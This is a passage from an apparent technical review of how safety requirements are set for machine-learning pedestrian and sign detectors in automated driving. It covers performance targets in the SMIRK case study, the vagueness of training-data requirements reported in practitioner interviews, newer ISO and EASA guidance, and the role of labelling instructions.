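Finally, a component can meet an average target even if it always fails in a particular situation, provided that situation is rare in the test set. SMIRK's final test data contain 1,031 images in which the pedestrian touches the edge of the picture. With its monitor running, the component found the pedestrian in 78% of them, compared with 98% of all images within 80 metres. Some of these pedestrians are leaving the camera's view and may be in no danger, but others are just entering it. Such cases make up only 0.5% of the images, so the component could have missed every one and still met its targets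 of 93% accuracy and at most 7% misses at close range. Borg and colleagues recorded the weakness in a log of known errors, as their method requires.

Shahbeigi and colleagues argue that no statistical guarantee can cover a systematic failure, one that occurs every time a certain kind of input appears. They say developers must eliminate such failures and repeat the safety process after finding any reproducible failure in validation. A team with only a 93% target would have no reason to do so, since it could count the same failure among the permitted 7%.

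### Why teams use targets anyway

One good reason practitioners use scores is that nothing closer to safety can be measured on a model alone. Hawkins and colleagues write that engineers generally cannot measure a model's risk directly, so they have to translate safety into measures of performance and robustness. A detector can cause harm only as part of a car, on a road, with a person in the way, and the developers who train it may be working with the detector alone.

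A score also lets organisations see whether they are improving. Vogelsang and Borg cite the ML researcher Andrew Ng, who therefore advises organisations to choose one number for each project. A common choice is the F1 score, which Shahbeigi and Hawkins define as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). However, a detector with 80% recall and 99% precision has the same F1 score (88.5%) as one with 99% recall and 80% precision, even though the first misses 20 times as many pedestrians.

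Researchers also want to compare systems. Borg and colleagues adapted most of SMIRK's requirements from an earlier pedestrian detector, which they say allows comparison with previous work. This is a sound scientific reason to keep a numerical target, but it does not show that the target is adequate for the new system's safety.

A client and a supplier can also write a score into a contract and check it on delivery. Vogelsang and Borg distinguish between performance on the training data, which developers can check as soon as training ends, and performance in operation, which a specification can state only as desired. Safety depends on performance in operation, but performance on the training data is much easier to agree on. Even that is hard to promise beforehand: Vogelsang and Borg quote a survey by Ishikawa and Yoshioka, which attributes much of the difficulty of dealing with customers to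 the impossibility of estimating or assuring the achievable accuracy in advance. A supplier therefore has good reason to accept only a score that a prototype has already reached. That score describes what the technology can do, which may be more or less than what the car needs.

Customers don't always put predictive performance first. The interviewee from finance often constrained models so that people could understand their decisions, and most customers preferred this even though it lowered predictive power. They could evidently state a requirement other than accuracy when they had a use for it. However, model teams in later studies also report that they seldom receive such requirements.

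### Tying the target to a hazard

Supporters of targets can reply that the problem is generic scores, and that a target can express a safety requirement if a hazard determines what the team measures, under which conditions and against which limit. Hawkins and colleagues require this in their guidance. They call for performance requirements on the outputs that the safety assessment has identified as safety-related, and warn that relying too much on a single measure can produce systems that meet their acceptance criteria and still behave in unintended ways. In their cancer screening example, the acceptable rates of true and false positives depend on how well human experts do and how closely a clinician checks the result.

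SMIRK has six performance targets, which apply when the radar reports an object less than four seconds from collision. The results below are for the detector and monitor together on the final test data, except the speed, which comes from running the whole system in the simulator.

| Target | Source of the number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 93% accuracy within 80 m | An example in the AMLAS guidance | 94.4% |
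| At most 7% of pedestrians missed within 50 m | Inspired by an earlier study | 3.2% |
| At most 0.1% false reports per image within 80 m | Inspired by the same study | 0.015% |
| At most one miss in five consecutive images, in 99% of sequences | Adapted from an earlier detector | 97.7% |
| Position correct to within 50 cm | Adapted from the same detector | Largest error 12.8 cm |
| At least ten images per second | Effect of reaction time on braking distance | About 19 per second at the slowest |

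These targets are much better than a single accuracy figure. The second and third set separate limits for SMIRK's two hazards, missed pedestrians and braking for no reason. The second also applies only at close range, so detector B in the earlier example would fail it and detector A would pass. The fourth limits consecutive misses.

A component can meet all its performance targets and the car can still hit someone. Borg and colleagues ran 25 scenarios with pedestrians in the simulator. The car began to brake at the first possible image in every one, but still hit the pedestrian in two. In one of these, no detection target could have prevented the collision, because the person started 20 metres ahead and ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second, which had hardly slowed down by the time it struck them.

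### How well SMIRK's numbers are justified

The distance of 50 metres has the clearest justification. It appears in *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* by Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020), the source of several of SMIRK's requirements. They assume a car that approaches a crossing at 60 km/h and loses 20 km/h per second when it brakes comfortably on a damp road, and conclude that it needs around 50 metres. Their figures give only 25 metres of braking. The other 25 would be a sensible allowance for a delay of 1.5 seconds before the brakes act. SMIRK travels at up to 70 km/h but brakes with full force, so 50 metres may suit it too. An engineer can check and correct this number because its basis is visible.

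Gauerhof and colleagues also had a reason for the limit of one miss in five images. They assumed a camera that delivers 30 images per second and a later component that ignores changes lasting a single image. SMIRK uses the same limit, but that reasoning does not carry over to it. Its camera delivers ten images per second, so five images cover half a second instead of a sixth. As Borg and colleagues describe it, SMIRK also passes only the most recent image to its detector.

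Borg and colleagues also tested a weaker form of this requirement than the one they wrote. The written requirement allows more than one miss in at most 1% of sequences, but the tables of test results use a limit of 3%. The complete component missed more than once in 2.3% of sequences, so it passed the test but failed the written requirement. Without the monitor, it missed more than once in 0.13% of sequences.

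The best-known target, finding 93% of pedestrians, has the weakest basis. Hawkins and colleagues list it among several example requirements without deriving it. Borg and colleagues say that they validated it empirically, first in a feasibility study and then in system tests. But the component they tested found 98% of pedestrians within 80 metres, so its braking in time is little evidence that finding 93% would be enough.

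The meaning of the 93% is also unclear. Accuracy counts true negatives, but Borg and colleagues point out that these are meaningless for a detector that draws boxes, because every empty part of every image would count as one. In the tests, they divided the number of correctly detected pedestrians by the total number of images, including those without a pedestrian. A perfect detector would therefore have scored only 96.3% on the final test data, and it would have failed the requirement if 8% of the images had shown no pedestrian.

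The limit on false reports also determines how SMIRK balances its two potentially fatal hazards, ghost braking and missed pedestrians. A detector gives each possible pedestrian a confidence value and reports those above a threshold that developers choose. Borg and colleagues chose 0.448 because it met the 0.1% limit on the development data. A higher threshold would have reduced ghost braking but caused the detector to miss more people. The published justification does not compare the two hazards.

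It is also far from obvious how much ghost braking the limit allows. SMIRK processes 40 images in four seconds. If false reports were independent and a single one triggered the brakes, a rate of 0.1% per image would cause ghost braking for about 4% of harmless objects on a collision course. Whether that is acceptable depends on how often a car meets such objects and how closely other cars follow it, but SMIRK's operational design domain excludes other traffic.

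Some of the errors in these counts are harmless. A detection counts as correct only if the detector's box and the true box overlap on at least half of the area they cover together, a threshold the team chose after discussing sample images. If the detector finds a child almost 80 metres away but draws a poor box, this counts as a false report, although Borg and colleagues note that braking would be right.

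### When one kind of pedestrian fails the target

SMIRK's final test data include three kinds of pedestrian in almost equal numbers of images: a woman in business clothes, a boy and a male road worker. The monitor, which rejects images unlike the training data, increased the component's misses from 74 to 87 for the woman and from 54 to 2,600 for the road worker. A likely reason is that the training data contained only two men and a woman in casual or business clothes.

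Subtracting the misses for the woman and the boy from the total shows that nearly all of the misses for the road worker occurred within 50 metres. Within that distance, the component missed him in 8 to 9% of images, more than the permitted 7%. It still passed because the requirement applies to all pedestrians together, and their combined miss rate was 3.2%.

These misses are also unlikely to be isolated. Once SMIRK's monitor rejects an object, that object stays rejected, whatever later images show. If it wrongly rejects a person, the car will not brake for that person at all. The road worker appeared in four of the 25 simulated scenarios, and the car braked each time, but four encounters are too few to reveal a fault of this size.

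Few companies publish enough detail for others to find this, but Borg and colleagues did. SMIRK is also required to identify pedestrians regardless of their appearance, but that requirement contains no number. If the team had applied the 7% limit to each kind of pedestrian, SMIRK would have failed it for the road worker.

### What the literature offers for choosing a number

Other teams have little guidance on setting such limits. A survey by Shahbeigi and Hawkins found that neither AMLAS nor its companion guidance for whole autonomous systems explains in detail how to write an ML safety requirement or judge whether it is adequate. The survey tabulates proposed solutions for problems of specification, variability, traceability and data, but has much less on safety metrics. It cites work by Berry showing that high or low recall does not translate directly into safe or unsafe operation, and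 a proposal by Herd and Burton to adjust scores for sample size, dataset coverage and how well the model's confidence matches its real success rate. Shahbeigi and Hawkins think suitable metrics are often specific to one application. For example, missing a speed limit sign is less dangerous on an empty motorway than on a busy one.

In a case study of a lane detector, Shahbeigi and colleagues propose a template for requirements. Each requirement states its context, a condition, a metric and its limit, the number of inputs over which the limit applies, a tolerated probability of failure, and a level of confidence. A bare accuracy target includes only the metric and the limit.

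The case study then derives a limit from the hazard. The car must not misjudge its sideways position by more than 0.66 metres for more than 143 consecutive images. Shahbeigi and colleagues assume that errors tend to persist, so that the probability of an error grows by 5% with each image. They calculate that keeping the probability of failure over the whole sequence below 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ requires an initial error probability under 0.027, which means an accuracy of at least 97.3%. Yet in the end they require only 88.9%, which permits four times as many errors. They say they balanced the calculated value against other safeguards in the system and the results of offline validation, but do not show how.

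The calculated value also depends heavily on one step in the arithmetic. It can be reproduced by multiplying 143 factors, *p* × 1.05*p* × 1.05²*p* and so on. With *p* = 0.027, the factors exceed 1 after about 75 images, which is impossible for a probability. If they are capped at 1, the limit on *p* rises to about 0.24, and an accuracy of 76% would be enough instead of 97%, with the same hazard and the same assumption about growth. Readers cannot tell from the published steps whether the chosen 88.9% is cautious or lax. The paper is short and leaves the full derivation to later work.

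### Performance by situation

Teams can avoid part of the problem by setting and checking targets separately for each situation. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, present a method for doing this. They divide the operational design domain by features such as weather and time of day, and estimate for each combination how reliable the component is and how uncertain that estimate is. If a component finds *r* people and misses *s*, their standard settings give

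expected recall = (*r* + 1) / (*r* + *s* + 2), and uncertainty = 2 / (*r* + *s* + 2).

With no data, the expected recall is 50% and the uncertainty is 1. As observations accumulate, the estimate approaches the measured recall and the uncertainty approaches zero.

Herd and colleagues tried the method on a modern object detector and a public set of driving images. These are some of their results for people:

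| Situation | Found | Missed | Expected recall | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear weather, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.083 |

The overall recall of 65.3% looks very certain and is close to the recall for clear days. It does not show how the detector performs in fog at dawn or dusk, where it missed 17 of 22 people. Those 22 are fewer than one in a thousand of the people in the data, so overall recall would still have been 65.3% if the detector had missed all of them.

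Using a model based on 22 observations, Herd and colleagues estimate that the true recall in fog is probably between about 10% and 44%. This range may be too narrow, because the model treats each person as an independent trial, and several of the 22 may have been in the same image. If the software also mistakes some clear days for foggy ones, the estimate for fog quickly becomes too optimistic, because there are so few real observations to outweigh the mistake.

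The method shows where evidence is missing, and an engineer can then collect more images in fog or exclude fog from the operational design domain. A moderate target for one situation requires little data. Showing a recall of at least 93% with 95% confidence takes 42 independent pedestrians if the detector misses none, and more if it misses any. But the total grows quickly as a team adds distance, clothing and partial views to weather and light, and rare combinations are hard to find on the road.

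CUBICS also shares two limits with the scores it refines. In the published experiment, missing a person on a distant pavement counts as much as missing one directly in front of the car, because the situations describe only the weather and the time of day. The second limit is that the method estimates how well a component performs in fog without determining how well it needs to perform there. Herd and colleagues suggest comparing the estimate for each situation with a required threshold, which engineers still have to derive from the hazard.

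## Why do requirements on training data stay vague?

When an engineer learns that a team has tested a detector on only 22 people in fog, the engineer has to tell someone what data to collect next and how much. The same need arises at the start of a project, when a team gathers the detector's training images. Choosing those images is a large part of designing the detector, but the instructions for choosing them can be very vague. A function developer with 20 years of experience in sensors and perception recalled a decision that "we shall collect data under varying weather conditions", and asked, "What does that mean?"

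This requirement rules out a dataset recorded entirely in sunshine, but not much else. Adding recordings from one rainy afternoon might satisfy it. The people collecting the data cannot tell from the requirement whether drizzle counts, whether they need snow or rain at night, or what share of the images should show each kind of weather.

### What ten practitioners reported

The developer was one of ten people Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2023) interviewed for *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors*. Eight worked for five companies: a carmaker, a developer of automatic driving, a telecommunications firm, a maker of industrial cameras and a smaller company that optimises deep learning. The other two were academic researchers who had worked with ML in industry. Contacts at the companies suggested the candidates, who included a safety manager,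 a requirements engineer and a data scientist. Each interview lasted 60 to 90 minutes.

The two interviewers marked 117 statements about training data and 77 about runtime monitors, and drew preliminary themes from them. They discussed these with a focus group of 13 people, three of whom they had also interviewed. Two other members of the team then assigned the statements to 17 themes in six groups. Eight themes in three groups concern training data:

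| Group | Themes | Who raised it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing guidelines for data selection | Selection is disconnected from requirements; it follows undocumented habits; there is no clear measure of variety; there is no clear criterion of completeness | Four interviewees lacked guidelines; six lacked requirements on variety and completeness |
| Unclear design domain | The design domain depends on the available data; the context is uncertain | Three interviewees |
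| Unsuitable safety standards | Standards focus on processes instead of technical solutions; they give no guidance on probabilistic effects in software | Five interviewees |

Data selection can be disconnected from requirements even when they exist. One interviewee gave the example of a requirement that images shall contain a road, which doesn't specify the road's properties. The person choosing images then has to decide between motorways and farm tracks without guidance.

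People often choose training data the way they have before. Heyn and colleagues call these "grown habits" and say that teams do not document them properly. They point out that training is iterative, so developers learn which data they need through experience and experiment. This is a reasonable way to improve a model, but it leaves no stated requirement to check the finished dataset against. A new colleague can see which images the team picked, but not why it picked them or which ones it never thought to look for.

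Several interviewees struggled with how to specify variety in the data. A test engineer wanted to know how much of the data should be in darkness, how much in rain and how much in snow. A researcher in functional safety asked whether there was a good measure of variety. When the interviewers asked about using such a measure to find enough data, the researcher called this extremely difficult and said, "I don't really have an answer."

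Some data requirements are easier to write. *An empirical investigation of challenges of specifying training data and runtime monitors* (Heyn, Knauss and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of the study, gives the example of a minimum brightness that images need for an object to be identifiable. Anyone can check an image against that limit, and engineers can reuse it in a runtime monitor. Variety and completeness, however, are properties of the whole collection, so engineers can't check them by inspecting one image at a time.

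The evidence on completeness should be read with slight caution, because the theme was not among the 14 preliminary ones the researchers drew from the transcripts. They added it and two others after the focus group, and then found statements that fitted it. The problem is probably real, but interviewees may not have thought of it as separate from variety.

A more serious problem is that Heyn and colleagues describe the dependence between the design domain and the data in both directions. In their table of themes, the design domain depends on the available data, while in their diagram, data requirements depend on the design domain. The quotations they print mostly support the diagram. The test engineer, for example, said that of course the design domain translates into data requirements. But the safety manager wanted to know "for what context the training data can be used", that is, where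 the system may operate given the data.

A team may collect data for the conditions it has in mind, find some of them poorly covered, and narrow the operational design domain (ODD) to match. But a team that always adjusts the ODD to its data has no independent way to test whether the data are complete. Images recorded in one city in summer would be complete for an ODD limited to those conditions, but the team would not learn whether they are adequate for the product it intended to sell.

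### Are habits the cause?

Heyn and colleagues also connect the problems to one another. In their diagram, undocumented habits lead to the disconnection from requirements and to unclear completeness criteria. An unclear design domain and the emphasis on processes in safety standards both contribute to the lack of guidelines for selecting data. Unclear metrics make variety hard to measure.

The researchers inferred these links by comparing the wording of the interviewees' statements. In their example, an interviewee calls a neural network a black box and later gives the cause, which is that the supplier will not reveal its details. The link between habits and disconnection has less support. The extended paper cites the remarks about varying weather and the share of darkness, neither of which mentions habits. The rest is the researchers' own reasoning that a team guided by convenience or tradition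 risks losing sight of what the task requires.

Both papers also report that six interviewees attributed the disconnection instead to missing requirements on variety and completeness. By this explanation, people fall back on habit because nobody has told them what to choose. The printed quotations fit this explanation better. In 2023, Heyn and colleagues described the links between the problems as causal. In 2024, they mostly wrote that the problems are related, which is the most that a comparison of wording can support.

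The right remedy depends on the cause. Heyn and colleagues recommend that companies select data more systematically, which should help if requirements are vague out of habit. If nobody knows how to express variety, a company could document every step of its selection process and still start from a requirement as vague as "varying weather conditions".

For the extended paper, the researchers presented their conclusions to six people at a meeting of a separate research project on requirements for automotive perception. All six agreed that research should find new ways to specify variety and completeness. Five agreed that companies should overcome their habits of data selection, and one was neutral. This is a weak test, because the six were taking part in research on requirements and were rating conclusions rather than explaining what had happened in their own projects.

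### What it would take to be complete

The difficulty of defining completeness does not depend on anyone's habits. Suppose a team wants complete training data for a pedestrian detector and lists the attributes it considers important: five weather types, four light levels, six road types, five speed bands and ten kinds of pedestrian. The numbers are invented. They give

5 × 4 × 6 × 5 × 10 = 6,000 combinations.

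If the team asks for 100 examples of each combination, it needs 600,000 images. Adding one more attribute with five values, such as how much of the person a parked car hides, raises the number of combinations to 30,000 and the number of images to 3 million. Each further five-value attribute multiplies both numbers by five.

A requirement for "100 examples of each condition" could also mean much less than this:

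| What needs 100 examples | Minimum with five attributes | Minimum with the sixth |
|---|---|---|
| Every single value, such as fog | 1,000 images | 1,000 images |
| Every pair of values, such as fog at night | 6,000 images | 6,000 images |
| Every full combination | 600,000 images | 3,000,000 images |

The minimum for single values depends on the ten kinds of pedestrian, since each needs 100 images and the same images can also cover the weather, light, roads and speeds. The minimum for pairs depends on the 60 combinations of road type and kind of pedestrian. Two teams could read the same sentence and build datasets that differ in size by a factor of 600. The smaller datasets can also have serious gaps. Even one with 100 examples of every pair may contain no child in fog at night, if it shows children in fog only by day and children at night only in clear weather.

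A required number of images does not specify how varied they must be. A camera that delivers ten images per second records 100 images of one person in ten seconds. The team could reach 600,000 images with 6,000 such clips, less than 17 hours of video, using only ten actors. A requirement that also set a minimum number of people or places would prevent this, but whoever writes it has to anticipate the problem.

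The team can also count only the attributes it has listed. If the list leaves out clothing, a dataset can include every listed combination and still contain nobody dressed like the road worker whom SMIRK's monitor often rejected.

### Why equal coverage may be the wrong aim

Some of the 6,000 combinations hardly exist, such as the highest speed band on a residential street. Others are too rare for a team to collect on the road. Suppose that 1% of a car's encounters with pedestrians happen in snow, 5% on unlit roads at night, 20% on country roads and 10% in the highest speed band, and that one pedestrian in 1,000 uses a wheelchair. If these are independent, all five coincide in one encounter out of 100 million. The team would have to record about 10 billion encounters to collect 100 examples, yet equal coverage requires as many examples of this situation as of an adult crossing a dry city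 street at noon.

But a team can't always ignore a combination just because it is rare. The imaginary car from the discussion of safety goals has one dangerous encounter per hour and may hit a pedestrian at most once in a billion hours. If the same shares apply, it has a dangerous encounter with a wheelchair user in snow once in 100 million hours. If it fails to brake in half of these encounters, it causes one such collision in 200 million hours, five times the rate allowed for all pedestrians together. By contrast, Pai's aircraft alert may fail in 2 × 10⁻⁴ of taxi operations, so a situation that arises once in 100 million operations would not matter.

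A team can therefore use its safety goal to decide when its training data are complete. In the earlier formula, a situation *s* adds *p*ₛ *c*ₛ *m*ₛ to the injury rate, where *p*ₛ is the situation's frequency, *c*ₛ is the danger of a miss and *m*ₛ is the miss rate. Since *m*ₛ is at most 1, the team can leave out a set of situations if their *p*ₛ *c*ₛ values sum to far less than the tolerated rate. It has to consider them together because thousands of negligible situations may add up to a large risk. Without a tolerated rate derived from the safety goal, a team cannot tell when its data are complete. The frequencies are also hard to estimate, partly because conditions may not be independent. Snow and darkness, for example, are both more common in winter.

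A team can use this criterion to determine which situations it needs evidence about, but not how many training images each one needs. A detector that has learned to recognise wheelchair users in daylight and people on foot in snow may also recognise a wheelchair user in snow. In another situation it may need thousands of examples to perform well. Developers find out how many images they need by training and testing, so some of the iteration the interviewees described is unavoidable. The team can still write down in advance which situations it will test and what result it will accept.

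Heyn and colleagues similarly propose linking the documents that describe a system's data to those that describe its intended conditions and hazards. If a hazard analysis identified a critical scenario, the people who gather the data would have to include it, which would give them a better reason for calling a dataset complete. The researchers did not try this idea on a project.

### What newer guidance requires

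Five of the ten interviewees found no suitable guidance on ML in the safety standards their companies used. A principal engineer explained that ISO 26262 limits hardware faults per hour but gives no failure rates for software and prescribes a process instead. A requirements engineer said the standard did not cover how to establish that data are representative. These interviews took place before ISO published guidance on the subject in December 2024, so part of the complaint is out of date.

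ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) has a full clause on data, which covers the life of a dataset from requirements and design to validation and maintenance. An annex analyses the gaps in ISO 26262 for ML, which suggests that the interviewees were at least partly right. But ISO states in the introduction that AI has too many uses, and changes too quickly, for it to give detailed requirements for achieving an acceptably low risk, so each project has to make its own argument that its system is safe.

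*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), a worked example published by the British standards body BSI, applies ISO/PAS 8800 to a road sign detector. Hawkins, who also led the work on AMLAS, lists what ISO requires for data. Developers have to analyse how insufficiencies in a dataset could lead the component to violate a safety requirement, write data requirements that prevent or mitigate those insufficiencies, and make each data requirement traceable to a safety requirement. This addresses the disconnection that Heyn and colleagues reported, because a team that follows ISO/PAS 8800 cannot ask for varying weather without saying which safety requirement makes the weather matter.

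The worked example starts from safety requirements such as detecting stop signs correctly in 95% of images taken within 80 metres. It arrives at five data requirements. One concerns labels, and the other four still leave the developer with decisions of very different sizes:

| Data requirement in the example | What the developer still has to decide |
|---|---|
| Images shall be "sufficiently representative" of those from the vehicle's camera. | How similar is sufficient |
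| All signs shall be ones found on UK roads. | Very little, because a regulation lists the signs |
| There shall be an equal number of samples for each sign. | How many samples, and whether equal numbers serve safety |
| Samples shall represent each viable combination of six features, such as rain, fog and glare. | Which combinations are viable, and how many samples each needs |

Hawkins adds that representative images should match the type and position of the vehicle's camera. In the example, the data come from a different camera, which the developers accept because its performance is comparable and its resolution identical. They may well be right, but the requirement gives a reviewer no limit beyond which two cameras are no longer comparable.

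The equal numbers cause a different problem because the imaginary developers have too few pictures of some wildlife warning signs. They merge these signs into a single class and discard surplus pictures of speed limit signs. This balances the dataset, but over a different list of signs from the one in the requirement. Hawkins also notes that developers should not balance the final verification data this way. The example adds images from the extremes of each feature and images of combinations that are hard for human drivers or earlier automated systems, such as partly hidden signs in fog and low light.

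The multiplication shown earlier makes the last requirement in the table hard to meet. Three of the features have four values and three have three, which gives 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. If every combination is viable, one image of each for each of the 43 kinds of sign would require 74,304 images, but the example's dataset has about 52,000. Hawkins does not say which combinations are viable. The developers find too few images with heavy rain and create synthetic ones to fill the gap, but the example does not give the number that would be enough, and none of its data requirements specifies a number of images.

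In aviation, developers look to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) reports that it published the second issue of its ML guidance in March 2024, proposed detailed specifications in November 2025, and proposed a third issue of the guidance in June 2026. The agency expects developers to control how they collect, select and label data, and to show that the data are representative. It also suggests that authorities ask applicants how they selected their datasets and whether their evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions. An applicant who has to answer these questions can no longer rely on undocumented habits, but the questions don't specify what a good answer would contain.

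Researchers who tried to apply EASA's guidance describe the same gap. Werner (2025), in *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications*, notes that developers must define an ODD for the learned part of a system and use it to manage the data. EASA specifies some properties of this ODD but gives no guidance on its format or how to define it. A year later, Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, writes that it is still unclear how developers should achieve EASA's objectives, because the agency does not specify the tools and processes. However, a two-year EASA-funded research project on approving ML applications produced a selection grid of methods for assessing whether data are complete and representative. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported in September that the agency is moving towards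 requirements for particular domains, so more specific rules may follow.

There is a good argument for leaving the numbers to developers. A mining truck that works all night needs a different share of training data from dark conditions than a shuttle bus that stops at dusk, so any figure that ISO or EASA chose would be wrong for most products. The new guidance requires developers to justify their choice, which is an improvement on the situation the interviewees described. However, there is no agreed method for working out the figure from the safety goal and the intended conditions, so developers still have to find their own.

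### When the law requires good data

The EU's AI Act requires appropriate and representative training data for high-risk AI systems, and its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires personal data to be accurate and limited to their purpose. *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do* (Wang and Groth, 2026) reports interviews with 14 practitioners in the EU about how they handle such duties. Ten had technical or managerial roles, and four worked in compliance at audit firms. The interviews took place between April and December 2025 and lasted about an hour each.

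The researchers found the 14 participants through professional networks and events. None is listed as working on perception for vehicles or aircraft. Most worked in finance or audit, and those from transport included one who predicted fraud and one who analysed staff data. The study can show whether a legal duty is enough to make data requirements precise, but not how carmakers select images.

Participants knew the GDPR well and the AI Act less consistently, and many took the rules seriously because they feared fines or audits. But they were unsure how to turn legal principles into daily engineering tasks. Several said that a model can do well on average but much worse for a particular group, and that fixes for this rarely had clear acceptance criteria. One data scientist wanted to fix such a gap while the business wanted the model in use, and said the matter became "a negotiation rather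 than a quality decision".

The study also suggests a cause of disconnection that is missing from Heyn and colleagues' diagram. The people who prepare the data and the people who train the model are often in different teams. A data scientist in health care said that the teams supplying the data "don't always know what actually matters for the model", so they struggle to decide what to check. A data science manager said that by the time data arrived, nobody really knew who had validated what. The modelling team may therefore know quite precisely what it needs, while the people collecting the data still receive vague instructions.

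Participants' tools recorded what had changed in a dataset or model but not why, the same weakness as the undocumented habits in the earlier study. When someone asked why a model used certain data, teams often had to reconstruct the reasons by hand, which one participant called "detective work we shouldn't have to do". The same person spent weeks each year on a 200-page compliance report. Another said their team drew diagrams of where its data came from only when something went wrong.

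Wang and Groth obtained some of these answers by presenting invented scenarios about a poorly served group, a dataset of unclear origin and a coming audit. The scenarios introduced these subjects, but the participants' accounts of what their teams would do are still informative. Several would refuse to use the dataset until someone had clarified how it was collected and whether its use was lawful. An engineer in retail admitted that their team might try it anyway, "just to see if it helps".

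## Why do labelling instructions leave the required behaviour open?

After a team collects its images, people mark the pedestrians in them by following a written instruction. Kognic, a Swedish company that labels driving data, calls this instruction "a specification of what you want to be annotated" in its guide *Annotation Instructions*. In practice, the instruction also specifies much of the detector's behaviour.

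### How a label becomes a requirement

Developers train and test a pedestrian detector against the labels, and neither step uses any other definition of a pedestrian. If the labelling instructions leave open whether a construction worker counts as a pedestrian, they also leave open whether the detector should report construction workers.

Suppose labellers mark construction workers as pedestrians 60% of the time, depending on who happens to get the image. Training commonly penalises a detector's confidence *p* by −log *p* if the label is "pedestrian" and by −log(1 − *p*) if it is not. The average penalty for construction workers is then

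−0.6 log *p* − 0.4 log(1 − *p*),

which is smallest at *p* = 0.6. The detector will therefore tend towards a confidence of 0.6 for every construction worker. With SMIRK's threshold of 0.448 it would report them all, and with a threshold of 0.7 it would report none. Whoever sets the threshold decides whether the car brakes for construction workers, probably without knowing it.

Testing can fail to reveal the problem. Suppose 1,000 people appear within 50 metres in the test images, but the labellers leave out 100 construction workers. The detector finds 855 of the other 900 people and none of the construction workers. Its measured miss rate is 5%, which is within SMIRK's limit of 7%, but it has missed 14.5% of all 1,000 people.

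Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, had four public datasets relabelled, with at least 11 people judging each object, and found many omissions from the original labels. In KITTI, a set of street scenes, the number of labelled objects rose by 60%, from 39,597 to 63,348. Part of the increase comes from the original labels' convention of excluding regions designated "don't care". Most of the missing objects were also small or doubtful, and only 961 were at least 40 pixels high with a class probability of at least 80% in the new labels.

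The new labels changed the scores of existing detectors but mostly left their ranking the same. Incomplete labels may therefore be good enough for choosing the better of two detectors, but not for checking whether a detector meets a limit such as 7%.

### What labelling teams reported

For *RE for AI in Practice* (2025), Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues asked people who work on automated driving how they write and use annotation requirements. They held 19 interviews at six companies and four research organisations between September 2024 and February 2025. Most lasted two hours, but one quality expert gave two four-hour interviews. The researchers count 20 participants, but their table lists 19 people, with the quality expert entered twice.

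They sorted the problems into five challenges:

| Challenge | Example from the interviews | Causes | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaps in edge cases | It is unclear whether a construction worker is a pedestrian. | Rare and ambiguous situations, little training | Unreliable models, rework, safety and legal risks |
| Ambiguity | Privacy law is unclear about what labellers may do. | Vague or overcomplicated instructions, no standard definitions | Biased labels, higher error rates |
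| Changing requirements | A team adds a property and sends finished batches back. | New laws, technology and edge cases, with no orderly way to update | Labels that follow different versions of the rules |
| Inconsistency | A supervisor changes a label after reading the rule differently. | Improvised definitions, poor communication | Variation between labellers, repeated rework |
| Limited resources | A team cuts its manual checks from 10% to 5%. | Low pay, high turnover, deadlines, poor tools | Skipped edge cases, missed pedestrians who are partly hidden |

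One researcher's example of an instruction that labellers may interpret differently is to mark only the visible parts of an object. A labeller has to decide, for instance, whether legs seen through the windows of a parked car count as visible.

Interviewees raised gaps in edge cases in 16 of the 19 interviews and ambiguity in 15. The evidence for the consequences of these problems is weaker. Saeeda and colleagues write that remarks by three interviewees establish a causal link from annotation requirements through data quality to the system's performance. The link is plausible because it follows partly from how training works, but the interviews could not measure it. One interviewee said that correcting labelling errors caused by tight budgets costs three times as much as labelling properly the first time. Another, a research engineer with about a year's experience, said that saving days on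 labelling had led to months of debugging.

A companion paper, *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025), also by Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, sorts labelling errors into 18 types under completeness, accuracy and consistency. It almost certainly uses the same interviews, so agreement between the two papers is not independent confirmation. The two participant tables list the same roles and years of experience, and the same quality expert appears twice. However, the companion paper gives different dates for the interviews, October 2024 to April 2025, so at least one set of dates is wrong.

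The companion paper reports that interviewees did not know which pedestrians counted as "relevant", for example whether to include one on a scooter. One project used a list of classes from the United States that did not include trams. Carmakers' requirements also reached labellers incomplete or altered after passing through several companies. Four industry experts reviewed the 18 types of error and found them useful for tracing failures and training staff, but they did not test how often each type occurs or how much harm it does.

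Several errors arose because labellers did not know what the data were for. A machine learning expert said that labellers often ask about this and believe they could label better if they knew. Another interviewee warned against drawing boxes too small, because underestimating an object's size causes problems in collision avoidance. A labeller who knows this can draw the larger box when an object's edge is unclear.

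The practitioners' recommendations fall into three groups: compliance with legal and ethical standards, better instructions, and quality assurance. They advised teams to consult lawyers early, try out instructions on labellers before using them, and record which version each batch followed. They also recommended having several people review difficult labels and paying bonuses for quality. Most of these recommendations help a team apply its rules consistently, whatever the rules are. Two deal more directly with what the rules should be. Teams should first identify the labelling errors that could create unacceptable safety risks, and labellers should take unclear cases to experts, whose decisions the team then records.

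### When the customer does not answer

If a customer leaves a question open, the labelling company may answer it with a default. *Mixed Signals* (2025), a research dataset of laser scans from vehicles and a roadside unit, comes with the instruction its makers gave to a labelling company. The instruction lists questions, such as what to do with reflections, and the default that applies to each if the customer gives no explicit answer. Most of the recorded answers are the same as the defaults. The defaults may be sensible, but they are meant for many customers, so they cannot reflect the hazards of one particular car.

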